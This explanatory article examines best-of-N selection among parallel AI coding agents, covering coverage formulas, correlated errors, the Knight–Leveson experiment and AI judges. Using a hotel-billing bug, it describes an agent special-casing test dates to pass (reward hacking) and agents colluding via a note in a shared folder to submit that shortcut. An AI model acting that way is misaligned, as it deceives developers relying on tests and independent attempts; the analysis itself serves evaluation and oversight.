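# Running several AI agents on the same task and keeping the best result: when it raises quality and when it invites reward hacking or collusion

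## What does it mean for AI agents to compete on a task?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in steps, reading files, running commands and checking the results until it has something to submit. Two runs on the same task usually produce different work because a language model picks its words partly at random. The quality varies, so developers often have several agents each do the whole task and keep the best result. This is called competition, but the word also covers arrangements in which the agents know of each other or meet repeatedly, and those go wrong in other ways.

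A hotel's booking software might have a bug in how it calculates the length of a stay. It counts the hours between arrival and departure, divides by 24 and rounds up. On the October weekend when European clocks go back, a stay from Saturday noon to Monday noon lasts 49 hours, so the software charges the guest for three nights instead of two. The developer writes a test for that weekend, adds it to the program's 39 existing tests, and asks five coding agents to fix the bug, each in its own copy of the code.

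One agent rewrites the calculation to count dates instead of hours, which gives the right number of nights for every stay. Two agents keep the hours but round to the nearest whole number of days. This corrects the October stay to two nights, but a guest who arrives at 11 p.m. and leaves at 10 the next morning has stayed 0.46 of a day, which rounds to zero nights, and pays nothing. None of the 40 tests includes a late arrival, so they miss this error. The fourth agent fixes the October stay but breaks two other tests, and the fifth leaves the bug as it was.

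Each complete try by one agent is an *attempt*. The *evaluator* assigns each attempt a *score*. Here the evaluator is the test suite, and the score is the number of tests a fix passes. The five fixes score 40, 40, 40, 38 and 39. *True quality* is what the developer wants, which is for every guest to pay for the right number of nights. The *selector* chooses among the attempts, often using an evaluator's score. It can be a test suite, a person, a vote, a second AI acting as judge, or a reward model, which is a model trained to predict how good people would find an answer.

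*Best-of-N* means making N attempts, y₁ to y_N, at a task x and keeping the one with the highest score, s(x, y). The rule does not use true quality, q(x, y). The two may coincide when a program can check answers against a known truth. But Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, point out that most real uses allow no such check, and that the standard practice is to choose by a learned proxy for quality.

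In the hotel case, three fixes tie at 40. If the selector breaks the tie at random, the developer gets the correct fix one time in three. The other two are *false passes*, wrong attempts that the evaluator accepts. A *perfect selector*, a hypothetical one that always finds a correct attempt if there is one, would pick the fix that counts dates. Over many tasks, its success rate equals *coverage* (also written pass@k), the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. This bug is covered at five attempts, so whether the developer gets a working program depends only on the selector.

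### From redundant software to parallel agents

Choosing among several attempts at the same task is an older idea than language models. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers of safety-critical systems had separate teams write versions of the same program, then chose each result by a majority vote among the versions' outputs. They hoped that separate teams would make different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in a 1986 experiment. From about 2021, researchers used a related procedure with language models, sampling many answers to one maths or programming problem and using a second model to rerank them. Voting keeps the answer on which most versions agree, while reranking keeps the answer with the highest score, even if it came up only once.

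By 2025, commercial products were offering this procedure as a built-in feature. In *ChatGPT Codex now offers multiple code options per task*, Gülen (2025) reported in June that OpenAI was testing such a feature in Codex, its coding agent. A user of OpenAI's forum copied the company's announcement into the thread *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. The announcement used the term "Best-of-N" and promised the feature to paying users from that day. As of May 2026, OpenAI's manual page *Codex CLI features* lists a command-line option for it that accepts one to four attempts.

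Cursor, a code editor built around AI agents, has a command named after the best-of-N method. In the example on its *Worktrees* manual page, three different models each try to fix a flaky logout test, one that passes on some runs and fails on others. Each model works in a separate checkout of the code, and the user's main copy doesn't change until the user picks a winner. Version 3 of the editor added a parent agent that comments on the results and an option to merge parts of several attempts into one. A merged fix is no longer best-of-N in the strict sense, because no single agent produced it and it has no score until somebody runs the tests again. GitHub's *Pick your agent* similarly invites subscribers to assign one task to Copilot, Claude and Codex and compare the results, though most of the post's examples divide a review among agents with different jobs, which is teamwork rather than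 competition.

In these products the selector is a person, perhaps advised by an AI, but it can also be a program. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it reported that the model solved 77.2% of the 500 real software problems in SWE-bench Verified, averaged over ten trials without parallel attempts. It also reported a "high compute" score of 82%. According to R&D World, Anthropic got that score by sampling several attempts in parallel, discarding every patch that broke the visible regression tests (which check whether old functions still work), and having an internal scoring model pick one of the rest. The hotel's developer could do the same and have a scoring model choose among the three tied fixes.

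### Three arrangements under one name

A reply in a thread on Cursor's forum, *Can someone explain what this Use Multiple Models toggle actually does*, describes the feature as "not collaborative agents, but competition" and adds that the models do not see each other. This is competition only in a weak sense, because each model is just given a bug to fix and has no more reason to outdo the others than if it were working alone. Choosing among such attempts can still fail. The agents may all make the same mistake, the selector may keep a wrong fix that passed its checks, or an agent may aim to pass the tests instead of fixing the bug, which it can do without rivals. But the agents cannot collude while they remain separated, because collusion requires some way for one agent to take account of another.

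An agent has a reason to attend to its rivals if the developer tells it that four other agents are working on the same bug and only the best fix will count, or if its training rewarded it for beating others. Blind selection does not create this incentive. The agent might work harder, but it might also take a gamble it would otherwise avoid, polish the explanation that the judge will read, or damage the other fixes if it can reach them. In contest theory, the branch of economics that studies prizes for relative performance, sabotage is a standard drawback of such prizes. Whether a given AI agent responds to rivalry in any of these ways is an empirical question.

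Markets provide a third arrangement, in which the same agents meet repeatedly and can see what the others did last time. Here the danger is that they stop competing. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI*, give the usual definition of *collusion*: several actors deviate from the rules in a coordinated way to gain an advantage at the expense of others. It can be explicit, with messages or agreements, or *tacit*, where each party watches and matches the others' moves without communicating. They list conditions that make it easier:

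- a small group whose members meet often and observe each other
- high stakes and clear gains for everyone in the group
- barriers that keep newcomers out
- a way to detect and punish members who break ranks, combined with weak monitoring from outside.

Simulated pricing programs have met enough of these conditions to learn to hold prices up without exchanging a message.

The five agents on the hotel bug meet almost none of these conditions. They work separately and only once, and each starts with an empty memory, so none can return a favour later. But suppose a firm sends every bug to the same five agents, lets them keep notes, shows them all the past results and pays for each accepted fix. The agents could then take turns winning, with four submitting weak work so that the fifth gets the payment. Human bidders have rigged public tenders in much the same way.

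### Telling the failures apart

The two agents that rounded to the nearest night made *correlated errors*, which occur when agents fail on the same tasks or in the same way without coordinating. Both tried to repair the calculation, but they made the same mistake because they run on the same model, or on models that learned from much the same code. Correlated errors can cause serious problems for some selectors. A majority vote among the three fixes that pass all 40 tests would choose rounding by two to one and reject the only correct answer.

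Suppose one of the agents writes a line that checks for the dates in the October test and returns two, leaving the faulty calculation in place for every other weekend. It scores 40 out of 40. This is *reward hacking*, getting a high score without doing the intended task. It is hard to distinguish from the rounding fix by results alone, because both pass the tests and fail guests. The difference is that an agent might well have tried rounding without the October test, but would have had no reason to write the line with the dates.

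Sriraman and Block also apply "reward hacking" to the best-of-N rule itself, when N is large and the rule picks answers with a high learned score but low true quality. This can happen even if no agent aimed at the score. *Overoptimization* is a useful separate term for choosing or training so hard on a score that true quality stops improving or declines.

To collude, the agents need a way to communicate. Suppose the developer forgot to seal off a folder of downloaded packages, and all five agents can write to it. One leaves a note there proposing that everyone hand in the line with the dates. If all agree, each passes the tests, and a developer who compares the five fixes sees the same shortcut five times, with no honest fix to make it look odd. The developer then loses the protection that running several attempts was supposed to provide.

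Not every note would be collusion. If an agent had used the folder to tell the others how to start the test database, it would have broken the separation between them, but the developer would probably have benefited. Idowu and colleagues treat distinguishing helpful cooperation from harmful collusion as an open problem for AI systems.

A developer who finds five identical bad fixes can look for the cause by changing the set-up. A single agent running alone may still hack the tests. If five agents run in properly separated copies of the environment, correlated errors will remain, but any collusion that depended on messages should disappear. This check is imperfect when the agents are copies of one model, because each may be able to guess what the others will do without communicating. Shared habits and tacit coordination are then difficult to tell apart, even in principle.

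### Absolute and relative scores

*Absolute scoring* grades each attempt against a fixed standard, such as 40 tests. *Relative scoring* grades it against the other attempts, as when a judge ranks the five fixes from best to worst. If all five fixes are wrong, they all fail an adequate absolute standard, but the judge still ranks one first and the developer receives a fix that does not work.

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, even when the evaluator reports them on an absolute scale. Sriraman and Block observe that multiplying every score by the same positive number would change nothing about which attempt comes out on top. Reward models, too, mostly learn from pairs of answers with a label for the better one, so the single number they give to an answer rests on comparisons. Sriraman and Block therefore measure success by *win rate*, the probability that the chosen answer beats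 a reference answer, with a tie counting one half:

win rate = P(q(y) > q(y′)) + ½ · P(q(y) = q(y′))

where y is the chosen answer and y′ the reference. Where answers are simply right or wrong, ranking methods by win rate or by average quality gives the same order. Elsewhere the two can come apart. A method that produces slightly tidier code than the reference nine times in ten, and deletes the booking records the tenth time, has a win rate of 90%, and no hotel would want it. The choice of measure even affects the verdict on best-of-N. Huang and colleagues had found it suboptimal when they judged it by average true quality, and Sriraman and Block find it optimal by win rate, provided that somebody tunes N properly.

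When agents are ranked against each other, an agent also gains just as much from spoiling a rival's work as from improving its own, whereas it gains nothing from a rival's failure under an absolute standard. Ranking also invites agents to collude by all doing less, because five agents that each do half the work end up in the same order as five that do all of it. Tests against an absolute standard would reveal the missing work if they were demanding enough.

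### Selection that changes the model

When the hotel's developer picks a fix, the choice doesn't change the agents. A bad choice leaves the hotel with one bad fix, and the same models work on the next bug. Developers of AI models also use selection in training, where it has a lasting effect on the model.

The method is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that behaviour with a higher reward becomes more likely. In a common form, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, the evaluator scores them, and the training program compares each score with the group's average. Suppose each of the five fixes gets 1 for passing all tests and 0 otherwise. Three pass, so the average is 0.6. The program then makes the three passing attempts more likely, each with a weight of +0.4, and the other two less likely, each with a weight of −0.6. Sriraman and Block note that current training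 of models to reason at length relies critically on such parallel samples.

Subtracting the average makes the scores relative, but it does not by itself make the attempts rivals. An attempt that cannot affect the others cannot pull their average down, so it can get a better weight only by raising its own score. The subtraction also does not distinguish between the three passing fixes. The fix that counts dates and the two that round each get +0.4, and a line of code that recognises the test's dates would get the same.

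Over many thousands of tasks, these small adjustments train the model to produce whatever the evaluator accepts. If the tests in training often let special-cased answers through, the finished model will tend to write them for bugs it has never seen. A developer who then runs five copies of that model on a new bug, hoping that at least one will fix it properly, may get the same shortcut five times.

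## How much can several attempts add to one?

Suppose an agent fixes the hotel's bug properly with probability p in one attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k separate attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

coverage of one task = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.2 of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67% with five attempts and 99% with twenty. If p = 0, extra attempts add nothing. Multiplying the failure probabilities works if the attempts are independent, meaning that one agent's failure doesn't change the others' chances. Separate runs of one model on one task are independent because each run makes its own random choices.

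Over a set of tasks, p varies, and the averaging has to come last:

coverage of a set of tasks = 1 − E[(1 − p)^k]

where E is the average over the tasks. Putting the average p into the first formula gives too high a number unless all the tasks are equally hard.

The error can be large. Suppose two agents each score 50% on a benchmark that runs each task once. The first has p = 0.5 on every task, so four attempts all fail with probability 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, and coverage is 93.75%. The second always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, so its coverage stays at 50% however many attempts it makes.

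For two attempts, the loss from uneven tasks has a simple form:

coverage with two attempts = 1 − (1 − μ)² − Var(p)

Here μ is the average of p, and the variance Var(p) measures how much the agent's chances differ between tasks. Dividing Var(p) by μ(1 − μ) gives the correlation between the results of the two attempts across the benchmark. This correlation is 0 for the first agent and 1 for the second. Attempts can therefore be independent on each task and still tend to fail on the same tasks.

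### Estimating coverage from a few attempts

In practice p is unknown, so an evaluation runs n attempts at a task and counts the c that succeed. The obvious estimate of coverage substitutes c/n for p, but it is too low on average. Suppose an agent with p = 0.5 makes two attempts, so that its true pass@2 is 75%. The estimate is 0 if both attempts fail (a 25% chance), 75% if exactly one succeeds (50%), and 100% if both succeed (25%), so it averages 62.5%.

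Researchers at OpenAI published an unbiased estimator in 2021, along with the first Codex model:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the share of groups of k that contain no correct attempt. In the example, one success out of two now counts as 100%, because the only group of two includes the success. The average is then the correct 75%. The hotel's developer had one correct fix among five, which gives an estimate of 20% for one attempt, 40% for two and 60% for three. The formula corrects only this statistical bias, so if the evaluator passes incorrect attempts, c and the estimated coverage will both be too high.

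### What coding agents gain

*Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper by Bradley Brown and colleagues, drew attention to repeated attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, a DeepSeek coding model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with at least one of 250 attempts. The issues varied widely in difficulty for the model. If it had had a 15.9% chance of solving each one, five attempts would have been enough to reach 58%.

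The gain from extra attempts slows because the easy tasks are solved first. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) measures the difficulty of a task with a single right answer as 1/p, where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. This is also the average number of attempts until the first success. A task with p = 1% therefore takes a hundred attempts on average, and a hundred attempts find the answer only 63% of the time.

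More recent agents start from much higher one-attempt scores. *SWE-Master* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as a software agent and ran it up to eight times on each issue in SWE-bench Verified. *CLIFFCOMPACTION* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026) ran Kimi K2.6 and GLM 5.1 up to five times on the same benchmark and up to three times on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Its method, compaction, shortens an agent's record of its earlier steps whenever the record reaches a set length. The table shows both papers' results next to the coverage that the first formula would predict from the one-attempt score if all tasks were equally hard.

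| Model | Benchmark | Attempts | One attempt | Coverage | Coverage if tasks were equally hard | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, retrained | SWE-bench Verified | 8 | 61.4% | 76.2% | 99.95% | 70.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 74.6% | 83.0% | 99.9% | 79.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 70.8% | 80.6% | 99.8% | 76.6% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 3 | 59.2% | 70.8% | 93.2% | 64.0% |
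| Kimi K2.6 with compaction | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 3 | 61.4% | 74.2% | 94.2% | 69.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 3 | 49.8% | 65.2% | 87.3% | 55.1% |

Coverage rises by 8 to 15 percentage points, a useful gain but far smaller than predicted if all tasks were equally hard. The first extra attempts add the most. On SWE-bench Verified, Kimi K2.6's coverage rose from 74.6% with one attempt to 80.4% with three, and two more attempts added only 2.6 points.

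These agents resemble the second of the two 50% agents more than the first. Song and colleagues saw the same pattern when they had two other models attempt thousands of training issues 3 to 12 times each. The models solved most issues either every time or never. With so few attempts, the split looks sharper than it is, since three attempts at an issue with p = 0.2 all fail about half the time. But the benchmark results also suggest this pattern. With compaction, Kimi K2.6 solved 70.4% of Terminal-Bench tasks at least once in two attempts, which gives a correlation of about 0.6 by the two-attempt formula.

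The last column of the table is lower than coverage in every row because the selectors sometimes passed over a correct attempt. The 69.7% for Kimi K2.6 with compaction came from a selector that Nguyen and colleagues trained on another model's attempts at the same 89 tasks. Selectors tested on tasks left out of the training scored 63.7% or 64.4%, not much above the 61.4% of a single attempt. A selector trained on only a quarter of the tasks scored 68.5% on all 89. It is unclear how much of the gain would carry over to new tasks, and on a benchmark this small each task counts for more than a point.

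### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Engineers who built safety-critical systems from several versions of a program hoped for something close to the equal-difficulty prediction. If versions fail independently and rarely, the chance that a majority fails on the same input shrinks exponentially as the number of versions grows. Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment tested whether versions do fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes that experiment's design and repeats the experiment with AI agents.

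In the original experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, without communicating. The program uses radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor against an incoming threat. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be included. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 output bits differed from a reference program's.

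To test independence, they took each version's own failure rate, p_i, and calculated how often two or more versions should fail on the same input by chance:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − Π(1 − p_i) − Σ p_i · Π_{j≠i}(1 − p_j)

The first product is the probability that no version fails, and the sum is the probability that exactly one does. The versions failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence. A later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault, mainly in the geometric calculations.

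The result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avižienis, who had proposed the method with Liming Chen, objected with his colleagues that the experiment had not followed the strict development rules the method requires. Knight and Leveson replied to their critics in 1990. Better rules might have removed some of the shared faults, but Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had shown in 1985 that even versions written entirely separately will fail together, rather than independently, if some inputs are harder than others for everyone. This effect is the variance term in the two-attempt formula, with inputs in place of tasks.

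Les Hatton accepted that the versions' failures were correlated. He concluded that several versions could still be worth their cost, since a system can become more reliable even if its parts don't fail independently.

The repeat of the experiment with AI agents supports both Knight and Leveson's result and Hatton's conclusion. Ron and colleagues gave the 1986 specification, word for word, to 69 combinations of agent software (such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor), model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. Over a million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

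Majority voting still helped. A single program failed on an average of 387 of the million inputs, while a vote among three failed on 131. For about two thirds of all possible groups of three, the vote never failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same rates, a vote among three would have failed less than once on average. Voting therefore achieved about 66% of the reduction expected from independent failures, and shared faults prevented the rest. The experiment covers only one programming task, and the models had learned from overlapping data.

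In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models attempt 224 programming problems in five languages and simulated majority votes on each test. A vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that the same programs would have produced if their failures had been independent. The figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from one model. Changing the model made much more difference than changing the programming language or the prompt. Programs with different patterns of failure often shared the same underlying fault.

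### Do different models make different mistakes?

When agents fail on the same tasks, coverage falls. If they also give the same wrong answer, as the two agents that rounded the hotel stay did, a majority vote can select that answer over the right one.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using published answers to multiple-choice questions from 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the first leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the second, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

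Two models agreed on wrong answers more often if they came from the same company or had the same basic architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they shared neither. One possible reason is that strong models mostly miss questions with a tempting wrong option, and they tend to miss the same ones.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a test of 15 models on multiple-choice questions. The models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among all 15 got 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, though that figure partly reflects lucky guesses.

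How strongly models' errors correlate varies with the task and with how researchers measure it. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculation problems and found correlations of 0.38 to 0.65 in whether they got the answer right. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events. It cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters.

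*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) separates repeated answers by one model from answers by different models. The task was to make Fermi estimates, rough numerical guesses at quantities that nobody can easily look up. Errors correlated at 0.906 within one model and at 0.591 across models. For an average of N equally correlated answers, a standard formula gives the number of independent answers that would be just as informative:

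effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) · r)

Thirty answers are worth 1.65 independent ones when the correlation between their errors is r = 0.591, and 1.1 when r = 0.906. The random part of the answers was close to independent, as expected with separate runs. After subtracting the average error for each question and run, the correlation between two answers from the same model was between −0.010 and +0.032. The answers shared the error specific to each question. Mistakes in the answer key can also produce this pattern, but an audit flagged only 5.5% of the questions, and removing them changed little.

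### When every model fails

Pairwise correlations between agents' failures don't determine coverage, because coverage depends on how often all the agents fail on the same task. Suppose three agents each fail on half of the tasks, and the tasks fall into four groups of equal size. In one case, all three agents fail on the first group, and a different agent fails alone on each of the other groups. In another case, no agent fails on the first group, and a different pair fails on each of the others. Any two agents fail together on a quarter of the tasks in both cases, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet coverage is 75% in the first case and 100% in the second.

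Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves the general point and measures the rate at which whole pools of models fail. His model for it has a share π of tasks that defeat everyone, while on the rest each model fails independently with probability a. Then all m models fail with probability

π + (1 − π) · a^m

Adding models shrinks only the second term, so coverage can never exceed 1 − π.

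On 330 competition maths problems, the best of 67 models solved 83.6%. Between them, the 67 models solved 94.8%, leaving 17 problems that none solved. In a separate test, 18 models left 5 of 63 hard programming problems unsolved. These counts of unsolved problems are small, so the true rates could be half or nearly twice as high.

Question format also mattered. Each of 130 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models. But when Chen removed the options and had the models write their own answers, 10 of 79 questions got no correct answer from any of them. Guessing explains much of the difference, because at least one of dozens of models is likely to pick the right option by luck. Coverage on open tasks such as software repair is therefore a better guide to what a pool of agents can do.

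### Mixing models or resampling one

Mixing models adds slightly more than resampling one model in the measurements so far, and only if the models are about equally good. Chen compared three answers from his best single model with one answer each from three models of similar accuracy. Errors correlated at 0.80 within the single model and at 0.42 across the different models. Combining the different models' answers was 2.7 points more accurate on average. On the maths problems the advantage was 2.0 points, too small to distinguish from chance.

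Mixing models of unequal quality lowered scores. Chen took a majority vote in each of the 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On average, the vote scored 10 points below the group's best member on hard questions and 2 points below it on easier ones, since two weak models can outvote a strong one. Adding a weak model to a pool cannot lower its coverage, but replacing a strong model's attempt with a weak model's can.

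Mixing models also appears to help coding agents more than repeating one model. Nguyen and colleagues list another team's result with one attempt each by Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5 on SWE-bench Verified. Alone, each model solved between 75.8% and 76.8% of the issues, and together they covered 84.4%. Three attempts by Kimi K2.6 covered 80.4%, and five covered 83.0%. The comparison is rough because Kimi K2.6 scored a little lower with one attempt, but the mixed group also gained more over its best member (7.6 points) than Kimi K2.6 gained from three attempts (5.8 points).

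### Several attempts or one longer one

A developer with five times as much computing could also let one agent work five times as long, revising its fix as it goes. If each extra stretch of work were a fresh chance, as good as the first, the agent would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, the same as with k separate attempts. A longer attempt does better than this when the agent can build on its earlier work, and worse when an early mistake keeps it on the wrong approach.

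Which of these happens depends on the feedback. The agent that broke two of the hotel's tests can read the error messages and repair its fix. The agents that rounded to the nearest night have passed all 40 tests, so they have no sign that anything is wrong, and more time would probably not help them. A fresh attempt might count dates instead.

Song and colleagues tested both longer attempts and multiple attempts with the same model. When they raised the limit on an attempt from 25 steps to 150, the success rate climbed to 61.4%, though it levelled off after about 125 steps. Running eight separate attempts at the longer limit and selecting among them raised it to 70.8%. This suggests that an agent should get enough steps to finish, and that any further compute is better spent on separate attempts. But it does not settle which approach works better at equal compute, because eight attempts use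 about eight times as much as one and the team did not test a single attempt of that total length.

Working longer helped when the agent could measure its own progress. Nguyen and colleagues had Kimi K2.7 speed up programs for graphics processors, where every new version can be timed. With compaction, the average speedup was 2.23-fold after 200 steps and 3.58-fold after 400. They did not compare this with the better of two separate 200-step attempts, but a second start from scratch seems unlikely to have gained as much.

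The cost of an attempt also grows faster than its length, because at every step the model rereads the record of all the earlier steps. If each step adds one unit of text, the model reads n(n + 1)/2 units over an attempt of n steps. That is 5,050 units for one attempt of 100 steps and 2,550 for two attempts of 50. Providers charge less for text the model has already processed, but rereading still made up 78% of GLM 5.1's bill on Terminal-Bench. Compaction, which keeps the record short, halved the total bill.

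The money could also go to one attempt by a better model. On Terminal-Bench, three attempts by Kimi K2.6 without compaction cost $92 and scored 64.0% after selection, while a single attempt by GPT-5.3 Codex cost $65 and scored 64.7%. With compaction, the three attempts cost $58 and scored 69.7% after selection. That beats GPT-5.3 Codex, but the selector's result on left-out tasks, which may be more reliable, only roughly matches it. On SWE-bench Verified, three attempts by GLM 5.1 reached 75.8% for $363, and MiniMax M2.5 reached the same score with one attempt for $35.

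## How well can the best attempt be picked out?

Extra attempts still raise coverage for the strongest agents of 2026. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (Buvanesh, Rouissi and colleagues, 2026) cites the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 4, a newer edition of the command-line benchmark, where going from one attempt to five raises coverage by 13.0 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 20.9 for Claude Fable 5.1. A user benefits from these gains only if the selector finds the correct attempts.

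A selector's success rate says little by itself, because it depends on the attempts the selector had to choose from. A more useful measure compares it with random choice and with a perfect selector:

share of the gap closed = (selector − random) / (perfect − random)

Random choice closes 0% of the gap, and a selector that does worse than random gets a negative share. Tasks that every attempt solves, or that none solves, don't affect this share because the selector's choice makes no difference to the result.

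*FunDM* (Panchal, 2026) reports results for random, judged and perfect selection on 100 software issues. Qwen3-Coder-480B had made eight attempts at each issue (seven at one of them). The judge, a much smaller model called Qwen3-8B, read the issue and the recent part of each attempt's record, then estimated the probability that the change would pass hidden tests. The selector kept the attempt with the highest probability. Random selection would solve 54.9 issues on average, the judge solved 74, and a perfect selector would solve all 100 because every issue has at least one passing attempt. The judge therefore closed (74 − 54.9) / (100 − 54.9), or about 42%, of the gap between random and perfect selection. With only 100 issues, chance could easily move the 74 by eight or nine, so the true share might be anywhere from a quarter to 60%.

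Another model in the same test, released for scoring answers and actions, solved only 44 tasks without further training, which means it closed −24% of the gap. By the same measure, the selectors in the last section's table closed between 34% and 65%. The selector that closed 65% had trained on the benchmark's own tasks, and on tasks left out of training the share was only about 20%.

### Tests and majority votes

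To select by tests, a developer needs a program that runs and a set of checks that describe what it should do. Tests have the advantage of observing what the code does, whereas a judge usually has to work it out from the text. But they cannot tell a correct attempt from a false pass. If a share p of the attempts is correct and passes, and a share f of the wrong ones also passes, then

P(a passing attempt is correct) = p / (p + (1 − p) · f)

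In the hotel case, p = 0.2 and f = 0.5 give the earlier one-in-three chance. Even with a stricter test suite that let through only 5% of wrong fixes, a passing fix would be right only 17% of the time if one attempt in a hundred fixed the bug properly. A passing result is therefore least likely to be correct on the hardest tasks, where people are most tempted to run extra attempts.

Running tests can also cost more than asking a judge. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, had to choose among many versions of a coding agent. Running one version on 50 programming tasks cost $6.00 and took 2.6 hours of processor time, while asking a language model which of two versions had the better code cost 4.4 cents. They had the model compare each new version with up to ten others and gave the promising ones priority for the full test.

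A majority vote needs no tests or judge, but it needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or letters. Two patches can do the same thing with different code, so a vote on code has to compare the programs' outputs. If 30% of attempts give the right answer and 40% give the same wrong one, running more attempts makes the vote more likely to pick the wrong answer.

### Reward models and single scores

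A reward model, unlike a vote, can pick out a rare correct answer. To turn labelled pairs of answers into single scores, developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians devised in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ))

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the two scores. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers that people preferred get a high probability of winning. A two-point lead corresponds to an 88% chance of winning.

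The scores become unreliable on answers unlike those in the training data. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) used a leading reward model to choose among eight attempts per problem. When GPT-5.2 had to name a legal chess move, the reward model's choices were right 58.3% of the time, compared with 52.7% for a majority vote. On expert-level questions answered by Gemini 3.1 Pro, its choices were right 43.3% of the time, compared with 48.0% for the vote.

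An AI judge is a general-purpose language model with a prompt that asks it to assess an attempt, for instance on a scale from 1 to 10. It needs no special training, so a developer can adapt it to a new kind of task by rewriting the prompt. But it often gives nearly every attempt a high score. *V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a programming problem on which a judge gave 12 of 16 attempts full marks, although only four were correct. On another problem, it gave the only correct attempt 8 out of 10 and a wrong one 10.

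*When the Judge Should Not Decide* (2026) reports that an AI judge giving single scores offered roughly no improvement over a majority vote when each had its full budget. The same judge was the best selector tested when the procedure tied its choices to evidence suited to the task. The result still needs replication, which the paper lists as the next step.

### Comparing attempts in pairs

A judge can also compare two attempts side by side and decide which is better. It then doesn't need a fixed standard for what a score of 8 means, and it can focus on where the attempts differ. For example, a fix that rounds a hotel stay to the nearest night seems reasonable on its own. If the judge also sees a fix that counts dates, it can look for cases where the two would give different answers, such as a late arrival.

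Singh and colleagues had models judge their own attempts in both ways, using the same ten-point scale. In the pairwise version, the model scores two attempts in one prompt, and the higher score wins. Each result gets a weight equal to the difference in scores divided by nine, with a small minimum, so a win by 9 to 3 counts six times as much as a win by 6 to 5. The method picks the attempt with the highest weighted share of wins. Comparing every pair among 16 attempts would take 120 calls to the model. The method needs at most 48 because it first gives each attempt a few opponents and then pairs attempts with similar records, as in a Swiss chess tournament.

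GPT-OSS-20B made 16 attempts at each of 165 competition programming problems. Comparing the attempts in pairs picked a correct one for 73.3% of the problems, while scoring each attempt separately did so for 66.1%. Pairwise judging also did better when both methods were limited to the same number of calls. With 64 calls for writing and judging combined, Qwen3-4B averaged about 45% on coding problems with pairwise judging and 33% with single scores. In another test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight patches for each issue in SWE-bench Lite and judged them by reading the issue and the patches, without running any code. Taking the first patch solved 26.3% of the issues, single scoring 28.3% and pairwise judging 33.3%.

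Guan and Du use five AI judges for each comparison, each assessing one aspect, such as logical soundness or domain knowledge. They run eight attempts through a knockout tournament of seven matches, and the attempt that more judges prefer advances. AI judges tend to favour an attempt because it comes first or second, so each judge sees every pair in both orders. If a judge's two answers disagree, the procedure picks one of the attempts at random.

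The table gives the percentage of problems solved when GPT-5.2 made the attempts and GPT-5-mini judged them. AIME and HMMT are maths competitions, and Humanity's Last Exam is a set of expert-level questions.

| Selector | AIME | HMMT | Humanity's Last Exam | Legal chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 66.0 | 26.9 | 12.0 | 52.7 |
| Reward model | 68.0 | 30.1 | 11.7 | 58.3 |
| Five aspects, each attempt alone | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 | 62.0 |
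| Pairs, one general question asked five times | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 | 61.7 |
| Pairs, five aspects | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 | 70.0 |

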